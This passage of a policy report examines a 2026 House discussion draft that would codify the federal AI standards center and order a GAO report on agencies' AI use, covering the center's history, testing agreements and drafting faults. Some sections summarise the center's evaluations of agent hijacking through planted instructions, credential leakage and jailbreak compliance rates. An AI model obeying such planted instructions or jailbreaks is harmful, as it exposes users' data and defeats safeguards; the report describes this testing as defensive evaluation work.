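# The federal AI standards center and government AI use in the Great American AI Act draft

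## What the draft is and what it says about the standards center and federal agencies

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a proposed United States law that would set national rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its 269 pages cover topics from AI lessons in schools to liquid cooling for data centers. Two parts concern the federal government's own work with AI. One would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models and develops voluntary guidelines for their security. The other covers how federal agencies use AI.

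The draft would give the standards center a basis in law for only three years after enactment, when the section establishing it would end. The main provision on government adoption of AI orders a single report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The provision contains no rules for agencies.

### The release and the four titles

Four other House members joined Obernolte and Trahan, giving the draft three backers from each party: the Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and the Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the announcement from Obernolte's office, invited comments from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" before formal introduction. Peters called the draft "an encouraging first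 step" but said it would not address every issue businesses and families will face, and he wanted to hear from the people it would affect. Franklin was looking forward to introducing the bill.

The sponsors gave no date for that. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that they published an e-mail address for comments. The draft came out two days after a White House executive order that sought early government access to new AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the reviews under that order as voluntary.

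The draft had support from members of both parties, but not necessarily from either party's leadership. Obernolte and Trahan are prominent members of the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, but neither holds a leadership role on the committee, according to *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft, saying in a statement that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

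The draft has four titles, which Trahan's office outlined in a *Section-by-Section Summary*:

- Title I, on the governance of frontier AI, holds both the center and the GAO report. It also contains protections for whistleblowers, a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, higher penalties for fraud committed with AI, and a study of government pressure on AI platforms over speech.
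- Title II covers the workforce. It would fund AI education, improve federal data on AI and jobs, and make employers disclose in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor.
- Title III, on cybersecurity, would extend through 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share information about threats, and would pay for security work on widely used open-source software.
- Title IV covers research and international cooperation, including shared facilities for testing AI and a national pool of data and computing power for researchers.

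### From draft to law

A discussion draft is bill text that its authors circulate before any member introduces it. It has no legal force, and neither chamber can vote on it. The first page of the text, headed *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has blanks for the bill number, the committee and the statement of the bill's purpose. A stamp in the margin dates the file to 9:26 a.m. on June 2. The drafting was also unfinished in places. Section 112 cites section 111 as the source of the center's disciplinary powers, which are in section 102. The sponsors' summary describes a section 234, on a corps of science teachers, that does not appear in the draft's table of contents.

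A draft becomes a bill when a member files it with the House clerk. The bill then gets a number and goes to a committee. Neither a draft nor an introduced bill is binding. To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical form, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Obernolte filed a narrower text, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It received the number H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft.

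The draft would codify CAISI, giving an office created by the executive branch a basis in statute. Because CAISI has lacked one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 without an act of Congress, and a later secretary could reshape it in the same way. A statute would remove much of that discretion for as long as it remained in force. The draft would add a section to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directing the secretary to establish the center within 60 days.

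Congress normally funds agencies in two steps, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, written for the Congressional Research Service. An authorization defines what an agency may do and often names a sum that Congress may later provide, but it supplies no money by itself. An appropriation lets the agency commit funds and make payments from the Treasury. If an authorization names a sum, any amount appropriated above that sum counts as unauthorized under the rules of both chambers.

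The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 through 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could provide less or none. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Trahan's office put the current figure at $15 million in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the draft. Full funding would be a large increase over either figure.

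Congress already funds the center, though it has never formally authorized it. The requirement to authorize first is a rule the two chambers made for themselves, and Saturno explains that Congress may choose to appropriate money anyway. In the House, a broad grant of authority can also satisfy the rule, without a law specific to the activity. Congress can therefore fund the center without codifying it, but codification would give the center duties defined by Congress and require the Commerce Department to maintain it.

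The draft's provisions on the center have sunset clauses, which end them on a set date unless Congress renews them.

### The agencies involved

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Much of what NIST produces for the AI industry is guidance that is voluntary for companies. The draft would keep that kind of work at CAISI and add some powers that do not depend on voluntary compliance.

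The Comptroller General leads GAO, which is part of the legislative branch. GAO investigates how the government spends public money and reports its findings to Congress. It can recommend that an agency make changes but cannot require them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, is most directly in charge of how the government adopts AI because it issues the rules that agencies follow when they use or buy it. Neither section 102, on the center, nor section 122, on the GAO report, gives OMB any duties, and neither tightens or replaces the existing rules for agencies.

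### FedScoop's account and the text behind it

On the day of the release, FedScoop described the draft as "laying groundwork for the codification" of the standards center and "calling for accountability in government AI adoption." The article reported the center's funding of $100 million a year and its main tasks: voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluations of AI systems, and monitoring of progress in the field. Citing a summary of the bill, it also reported that GAO would have to evaluate the government's progress in adopting AI, identify federal laws that affect AI innovation or burden its infrastructure, and make recommendations.

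Both matters are easy to find in the draft's text, though they differ greatly in size.

| Section | Pages | Subject | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 10–29 | Establishes the center and sets its duties, funding and hiring powers | Ends three years after enactment |
| 111 | 29–43 | Safety disclosures and incident reports by AI developers | Ends three years after enactment unless renewed |
| 112 | 44–66 | Private audits of large developers, by auditors the center licenses | Ends three years after enactment unless renewed |
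| 122 | 77–78 | GAO report on AI innovation and federal adoption | One report, due within a year of enactment |

"Laying groundwork" is a fair description of a draft that nobody had yet introduced, but if Congress enacted the text, section 102 would codify the center without any further law. Besides giving the center voluntary tasks, the draft would bring it close to being a regulator. Sections 111 and 112 apply to companies that build frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies would have to report serious safety incidents to the center. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the center. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day, but the center could not impose the penalty itself. The US Attorney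 General, or a state attorney general who had opted into the scheme, would have to sue for it. Trahan's office described this role more directly than the press coverage did, calling CAISI the "lead administrator" of the draft's safety regime in its answers to common questions.

The expiry date got much less attention. Roll Call gave it one sentence. FedScoop's article and the sponsors' summary leave it out, though the summary does mention that the bar on state laws would lapse after three years. The omission matters because "codify" suggests permanence to most readers, while under this text the center's statutory basis would need renewal within a single presidential term.

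FedScoop's other phrase, about accountability, is harder to match to the draft. Section 122 is less than two pages long and does not contain the word. It orders a report on "regulatory impediments to innovation in artificial intelligence systems," and an evaluation of the government's own AI adoption is one of several items in that report. GAO would assess agencies' progress, collect examples of AI helping them serve the public, and suggest ways to use it more. An outside evaluation does hold agencies to account in a weak sense, since Congress could question their leaders about the findings. But the section's only deadline is for the Comptroller General, and no agency would have to change how it uses AI.

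## The center before the draft: origin, work and missing legal basis

By June 2026, the office that the draft would write into law had operated for two and a half years without a statute. In that time, the Commerce Department had renamed it and changed its priorities, and two bills to make it permanent had lapsed in Congress.

### Founding in November 2023

The Commerce Department announced the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, on November 1, 2023, during an international summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom. NIST (2023), a call for members of the institute's research consortium published on November 2, described the institute as "announced yesterday." The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also gives the date as November 1. By November 17 the institute was holding a workshop at the Commerce Department,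 according to NIST's text of the opening remarks. FedScoop's article on the draft dates the founding to late 2024, about a year too late. FedScoop may have been thinking of the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, which the Commerce Department had planned for November 2024.

The institute came out of an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed two days before the announcement. It was to help the Commerce Department carry out its responsibilities under the order, with a focus on evaluating the most advanced models. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

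The 2020 law that the draft would amend gave NIST a general mandate for AI research and standards, so the institute's work had a legal basis even though the institute itself did not. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that had prompted the institute's creation. The institute stayed open because the department could still run it as part of NIST.

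### The 2024 bills

In April 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with two colleagues. The bill would have authorized the institute by name, along with test facilities at national laboratories and prize competitions for AI research. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July.

The House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, was narrower. Its sponsor was Jay Obernolte, who would release the Great American AI Act draft less than two years later. The bill would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST, leaving the word "safety" out of the center's name. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024.

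Much of the industry wanted the bills to pass. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. Neither bill got a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Time was one obstacle, because the House committee acted less than two months before a presidential election and the two chambers would still have had to reconcile a broad bill with a narrow one. Conservatives also resisted. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wanted the Senate bill to pull back on diversity programs, and he became the committee's chairman after the election. The institute was closely associated with the departing president, so its supporters had reason to expect a harder time in the next Congress.

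### The new name and the new mission

Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on June 3, 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would stay inside NIST and have six tasks, which overlap with the mission the Department of Commerce (2023) announced at the founding but differ in emphasis.

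| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models; ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Guidelines and voluntary standards, chiefly for security |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Evaluate adversaries' systems, look for backdoors and track how widely people adopt them |
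| Other governments | Align work with partner institutes, such as the UK's | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |
| Industry | One partner among several, with universities and civil society | The center is its main point of contact in the government |

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Harvard fellow Paulo Carvao (2025) described a change of direction, from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, was less concerned. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

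The task lists give each side some support. The center kept the institute's most distinctive work, testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Social harms largely disappeared from the list. Akin Gump's 2023 summary listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's subjects, but neither appears in Lutnick's six tasks. The biggest addition was scrutiny of foreign models, which in practice has meant Chinese ones.

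The White House gave the center more work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a list of federal policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. It asked the center to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It also asked NIST, including the center, to publish guidance to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own purposes. This guidance is one of the few parts of the center's work that concerns the government's own use of AI.

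### How the center tests models

The center can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Its first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, a month before the draft came out. By then the center had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, so its change of mission had affected its dealings with companies as well as its public statements.

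NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers give the center access to models before release, often in versions with safeguards reduced or removed. A normal commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, which makes it hard to tell whether it could fulfill them. Evaluators can measure what the model is able to do once those refusals are removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The center can also test models after release.

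By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. It keeps some results private because companies would be less willing to share unreleased models if the results became public. As a result, outsiders can judge the quality of the center's work only from the evaluations it has chosen to publish.

One of those, from January 2025, concerned agent hijacking, in which an AI agent reading e-mail or web pages for its user follows instructions that an attacker has planted there. The institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for measuring this weakness. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then designed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. When they tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57%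 to 80%. A model could therefore look safe on a standard test and still be easy for someone who had studied it to hijack, which is a practical argument for using expert testers as well as a fixed benchmark.

The center's best-known publication is its September 2025 comparison of Chinese and American models. It set three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluators used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that the center had built with universities and other agencies. The main results were:

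- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on the American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.
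- With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.

The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, by the center's count. Unlike the other measures, this one requires someone to judge which narratives are misleading. The security results rest on more concrete outcomes, such as whether an agent in a simulation sent out a user's login credentials. They are more useful to a company or agency choosing a model, though all seven models are now old and the results are weak evidence about their successors.

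### A small office that depends on cooperation

The center has done this work with very little money. Its appropriation of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 was no larger than the institute's for fiscal 2024, and it limits what the department may spend on the center without setting a minimum. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, put that amount at about one-eighth of the annual budget of the center's British counterpart. The story called the center "tiny" and noted that it had lost staff.

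Because no statute establishes the center, an administration can redirect it, as Lutnick did, or close it. Congress's main way to resist is to attach conditions to the center's funding.

The center also cannot require a company to provide a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets binding national standards. An AI developer that disliked the center's findings could ignore them or stop supplying models.

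Writing the center into law would protect it from a secretary's change of mind, but would not by itself give it power over companies. The 2024 bills would have kept companies' work with the center voluntary. Congress would have to grant such powers separately, as the 2026 draft does.

The voluntary approach may make companies more open, since the center cannot punish them. The center obtained models with their safeguards removed, which companies might have resisted giving to a regulator. But the approach works only as long as companies see a benefit in taking part. The five developers with agreements are among the largest in the country, and the center cannot compel a developer that prefers to stay out.

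### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's June 2 order is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns cybersecurity. It directs several agencies to strengthen the defenses of government systems within 30 days and orders a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 sets up the early review of new models.

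The first of the review's two parts is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model," and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. This designation depends on a model's cyber capabilities, whereas the draft defines frontier models by training compute.

The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building would count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners." The company can also work with officials to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, not from the public release. The order states that nothing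 in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

An earlier version would have gone further. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) says Trump was expected to sign it on May 21, but the administration delayed it over disagreements about how much oversight was compatible with innovation. That version allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

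The order never mentions CAISI. It gives the lead to the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defense. These agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and the center could contribute through that consultation. BGR found that the secretary was added to the consultation only after the May version. The White House's list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about the threshold includes neither the commerce secretary nor NIST.

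This was an odd result for an office that Lutnick had made the industry's main contact in government, and that had announced three new testing agreements four weeks earlier. The order does not cancel those agreements, and its review covers only cyber capabilities, while the center also looks at biological and chemical risks. A plausible reason for the choice is that Lutnick's 2025 statement had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations, while the order called for classified ones. Still, the order left two federal channels for testing models before release, and security agencies control the newer one.

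The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework. The administration finalized it in August but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had already argued, in an op-ed published with their draft, that the order was not enough and that lasting rules would need an act of Congress. They are right about durability, since this president or the next can revoke the order with a signature.

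### The center in late 2026

The center's position weakened after the draft appeared. It had already lost one director in April, when the department hired him and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, stayed about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20. The head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director since then.

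The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The center has no power to give orders, and publishing is one of its few ways to influence companies that do not want to cooperate, so stopping weakened it more than it would have weakened a regulator.

On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of a new era. By mid-October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The draft was written in the spring and uses the older name.

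Control over the center was shifting too. On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the report, including a Commerce Department official's account that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If that is right, the White House became involved around April, before either the executive order or the draft.

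The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts agree on the direction of the change, but it is unclear how formal it was or how many people it affected.

Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The evidence so far favors the critics, because the center's reports had already stopped and its funding had not gone up.

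## How the draft would establish the center and what it would have to do

In June 2026 CAISI's mission still came from a statement by the commerce secretary. Section 102 of the draft would put a mission into law by adding section 5304 to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The new section would give the center five purposes and its director 27 duties, most of which involve voluntary guidance, testing or research. Two of the draft's cross-references lead to the wrong duty, and the draft defines "foreign adversary" but uses "foreign competitor" in the duties.

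### Setting up the center

The commerce secretary would have 60 days from enactment to establish the center. In doing so, the secretary would have to consult the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The secretary could also choose to consult other agency heads. None of these officials could veto the secretary's plans.

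The secretary would then have three months to appoint a director. If the department used all the time available, the center could go without a director for about five months after enactment. Section 111 gives the director 180 days from enactment to open a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents, so a director who started on the last day allowed would have about a month to build it.

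The secretary alone would choose the director. Section 102 does not require Senate confirmation, set any qualifications or protect the director from dismissal. In April 2026, the department fired a new director within days, and it could do the same under this text. A House bill with a similar section 5304, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would at least require the secretary to choose someone with relevant experience.

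Section 102 also does not account for the center that already exists. It orders the secretary to "establish" a center with the same name, but has no clause transferring the existing center's staff or its testing agreements with companies. The secretary would presumably declare the existing center to be the new one. The draft also does not place the center inside NIST. The drafters may have taken that location for granted, since the center's first duty is to collaborate with "laboratories and other organizations" of NIST, but a secretary could put it elsewhere in the department. The House bill puts the center in NIST and lets the secretary study whether to move it, with the results going to Congress.

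The center's five purposes are:

- to maintain American leadership in AI research and evaluation, including work on robustness and interpretability
- to speed up secure innovation and the adoption of AI
- to improve the security of the "U.S. technology stack"
- to measure and mitigate national security risks related to AI
- to help companies adopt good practices and share information with the government

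The draft defines two of the technical terms. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Interpretability is how well people can understand the way a model processes information and arrives at its outputs, including how well they can find the causes of deceptive or harmful behavior.

The word "mitigate" would give the center a broader role than the draft's other purposes do. If the center found that a model helps people make weapons, reducing that risk would be part of its job. Under the House bill, the center would measure risks and pass information between companies and agencies so that others could mitigate them.

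### The 27 duties

The director "shall carry out" every duty on the list, which runs from (A) to (AA). The draft does not rank these duties, so a small office would have to set its own priorities even though the law would require all of them. Earlier House texts were less strict. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put forward in April, lists activities that the center's work "may include."

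The duties overlap, but they fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidance | A, E, H, I, P, Q | Guidelines for protecting models from theft and tampering |
| Evaluation of AI systems | B, F, Y | Tests of a foreign model for security flaws |
| AI progress | D | Comparisons of how close countries are to technical milestones |
| Test methods and data quality | J, L, O, S, V, W | Checks on whether existing tests work |
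| Synthetic content | K | Guidelines for watermarking AI-generated images |
| Supply chains | T | A study of weak points in the supply of semiconductors |
| International work | C, G, M, AA | Test environments built with allies |
| Help and advice within the government | N, U, Z | Resources for agencies that evaluate AI systems |
| Workforce | R | A list of occupations with priority for training |
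| Private auditors | X | Licenses for the firms that audit large developers |

**Security guidance.** Under duty (A), the most specific, the center would produce guidelines and voluntary standards against seven kinds of attack, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, model serialization attacks and model extraction. In a model serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when another person opens the file. In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The guidance is for "covered entities," meaning companies, nonprofits and consortia that have shown they can develop or evaluate advanced AI systems, which excludes businesses that only buy AI tools.

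Duty (H) would give people who run the systems used to train models tools for detecting problems such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change a model's behavior. Duty (P) covers safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Duty (Q) would require the center to consult the secretary of homeland security and the head of CISA in preparing a toolkit on recovering from cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

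Duty (B) would have the center evaluate American and foreign systems, measure how far foreign competitors have adopted AI, and look for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign activities" that result from using a competitor's system. The center already did much of this in its 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the center could test them without the company's permission. The center does need permission to test unreleased American models. Duty (B) orders it to evaluate American systems but gives it no right to obtain them, and does not mention the voluntary agreements that now provide access. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would require the center to set up a process for such agreements, covering both classified and unclassified tests.

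American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, wrote in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that CAISI would serve as the government's "technical authority on frontier AI." The range of the center's duties supports that description, but it would not be the only authority, because the NSA would still decide which models count as covered frontier models under the June 2 executive order.

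**AI progress.** Under duty (D), the center would follow AI trends at home and among competitors, comparing their security practices and their progress toward "key milestones", which the center would choose. One candidate is the development of AI systems that can do AI research with little human help, since they could speed up progress toward the other milestones. The House Science Committee added this subject to the separate House bill by voice vote, through an amendment from Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The draft would allow the center to study such systems but wouldn't require it.

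Duty (L) would have the center catalog the tests that companies and universities use, check whether they work, and document tools for measuring reliability, accuracy and robustness. The checking matters because the center's work on agent hijacking found that the standard attacks had greatly understated how easily a model could be hijacked. Duty (O) would add meetings twice a year at which agencies and companies share methods. It is also supposed to speed up national standards for AI in fields such as biotechnology, agriculture and health care.

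**Synthetic content.** Duty (K) covers ways to detect AI-generated material, trace where content came from and label it. The draft does not define watermarking. The Senate bill that supplied this duty defines watermarking as embedding information that is "intended to be difficult to remove." Without that condition, the center could count a label in an image file's metadata as a watermark, even though anyone can remove it in seconds.

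Duty (T) would require the center to study supply chain vulnerabilities in the hardware that AI depends on, including semiconductors, in consultation with other relevant agencies. It would give the center nothing to enforce. The center would need different experts for this study than for testing models.

Under duty (C), the center would support NIST's efforts to lead international standards on AI, and under duty (M) it would work with foreign counterparts to make research and standards compatible. Duty (AA) goes further by having the center coordinate American participation in international forums on AI standards, evaluations and "governance," in consultation with the secretary of state. Governance can cover almost any rule for AI, so this duty would involve a technical office in diplomacy. The 27 duties do not include the task Howard Lutnick set in 2025 of guarding against burdensome foreign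 regulation.

### Which outputs would be voluntary

Section 102 would not itself require AI developers to follow the center's guidance. Duties (A), (E), (H), (K) and (W), which cover most of the center's standards and guidelines, use the word "voluntary". Duty (O) calls for national standards in particular industries without using that word, but it provides no way to impose them. Duty (O) comes from the Senate bill, which its sponsors presented in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) as a way to promote voluntary standards.

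The center's guidance could still affect companies indirectly. Section 111 would require large frontier developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards and recognized best practices into their safety frameworks. A developer could ignore a CAISI standard, but it might then have to explain its approach publicly, and an auditor would read the explanation. This would give the center's guidelines more weight than they have now.

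Duty (F) would have the center assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information," the same wording as the Senate version. The draft adds the audit reports required under section 112, which large developers could not choose to withhold. Only duty (X), under which the center would license the auditors and set their qualifications, clearly goes beyond advice.

### The director's access to the White House

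Section 102 would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes. That office is made up of the president's staff bodies, including OMB and OSTP. The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to OSTP and to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's main forum for national security and foreign policy.

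The draft would let the center's director go directly to the NSC. The head of a small office inside NIST would normally go through the head of NIST and the commerce secretary. Under the draft, a director who found that a model could help attack power grids could take the evidence to the NSC without their approval. The director could do this only on matters within the center's duties, but the center would have 27 duties, so this restriction would rule out little.

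The guarantee might not cover decisions made outside the Executive Office of the President. The executive order of June 2, for example, left CAISI out of the new model reviews. If section 102 had been law, the director would have had a good claim to join White House meetings on the order. But the guarantee might not have covered the reviews themselves, because the agencies in charge of them (the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA) are not part of the Executive Office. A White House that wanted to keep the center out of a decision could therefore hand the decision to a department.

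A seat in a meeting also carries no vote, and the secretary who appointed the director could dismiss them for using the direct line too freely. Critics of the October 2026 plan to move center officials to the White House worried instead that political staff would change the center's findings. Section 102 lacks the scientific integrity clause in Obernolte's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, which would have let employees and outsiders report violations confidentially.

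### The yearly report to Congress

The director would report each year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, within 90 days of the president's budget request. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both Obernolte and Trahan sit, is not on the list. The report would have to cover seven subjects:

- the center's budget
- its coordination with other agencies
- its goals, priorities and measures of success
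- trends in computing, energy, semiconductors and the workforce, with any bottlenecks that might call for new laws, regulation or deregulation
- the state of international competition, including how other countries' capabilities and investments compare
- gaps in the center's own staff and ways to fill them
- model capabilities that matter for security, both those that exist and those that could plausibly appear in the coming years

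The 2024 House bill required only a budget and a description of goals and priorities. The expanded list would turn an administrative report into a yearly assessment of AI. The last item would probably be the most useful, because the center would have to record its expectations about dangerous capabilities before they arrived, and Congress could compare those forecasts with what happened. When the center stopped publishing safety reports in 2026, a legal duty to report would have given Congress a stronger basis for demanding answers.

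The draft neither requires the report to be public nor provides for an unclassified version. The reporting requirement begins with the fiscal 2027 budget, which the president was due to submit in February 2026, so the first deadline would almost certainly have passed before the draft could become law. In practice, the first report would be the one for fiscal 2028.

### The drafting faults and what they would do

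The most consequential drafting error is in the consultation clause. It requires the director to consult OSTP, the intelligence agencies and the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security when developing evaluation methods and when conducting "the evaluations and assessments under paragraph (1)(C)." But (1)(C) concerns international standards, and the evaluations are in (1)(B). Read literally, the clause would make the director consult the security agencies about designing a test but not about running it, even though they hold much of the expertise and classified information relevant to testing biological or nuclear capabilities. A careful director would consult them anyway, and a court might treat the wrong letter as an obvious error, but a director who wanted to avoid the consultation could cite the text.

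The mismatch between "adversary" and "competitor" would affect the scope of the center's work. The draft defines "foreign adversary" as a "covered nation" in the U.S. Code, which lists North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. But the center's duties use the term "foreign competitor" instead, which the draft doesn't define. A competitor could be a country or a company, and it could be friendly. French companies compete with American AI developers, so the center could end up looking for "malign foreign activities" connected with the use of French models. North Korea, by contrast, is an adversary but hardly a competitor in building AI. An advantage of the broader term is that the center could test any foreign model without first deciding whether its country of origin is hostile. However, each director would decide who counts as a competitor, and the definition that Congress had apparently meant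 to use would have no effect.

The other wrong cross-reference is in the clause on the yearly report, which must cover any strategic bottlenecks "identified pursuant to subsection (c)(1)(G)." Duty (G) is about red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and sharing test environments with allies. No duty requires the director to identify strategic bottlenecks, though the studies of hardware supply chains and AI progress could identify some. A director could therefore leave this part of the report empty and still comply with the text. The report would still have to assess computing, energy, chips and workers, which the same item requires separately.

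Other faults are smaller:

| Place | Fault | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) and (g)(2) | Refer to required "coordination," though the draft requires only consultation | Very little; the director would report on consultation |
| (c)(1)(B) | Covers systems "developed and evaluated" by a foreign competitor | Could exclude a system that its maker never evaluated |
| (c)(1)(E) | Has "competitive robustness," although the defined term is "adversarial robustness" | Leaves the center to guess what it should write guidelines on |
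| (c)(1)(X)(iv) | Breaks off after "or, as appropriate" in a list of where the center can refer audit findings | Omits a recipient, perhaps the state attorneys general |
| Amendment to section 5002 | Renumbers the existing definitions to make room for five new ones but adds two | Leaves three numbers unused |

None of these would stop the secretary from establishing the center. They are also normal in a discussion draft.

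### Where the mixed wording came from

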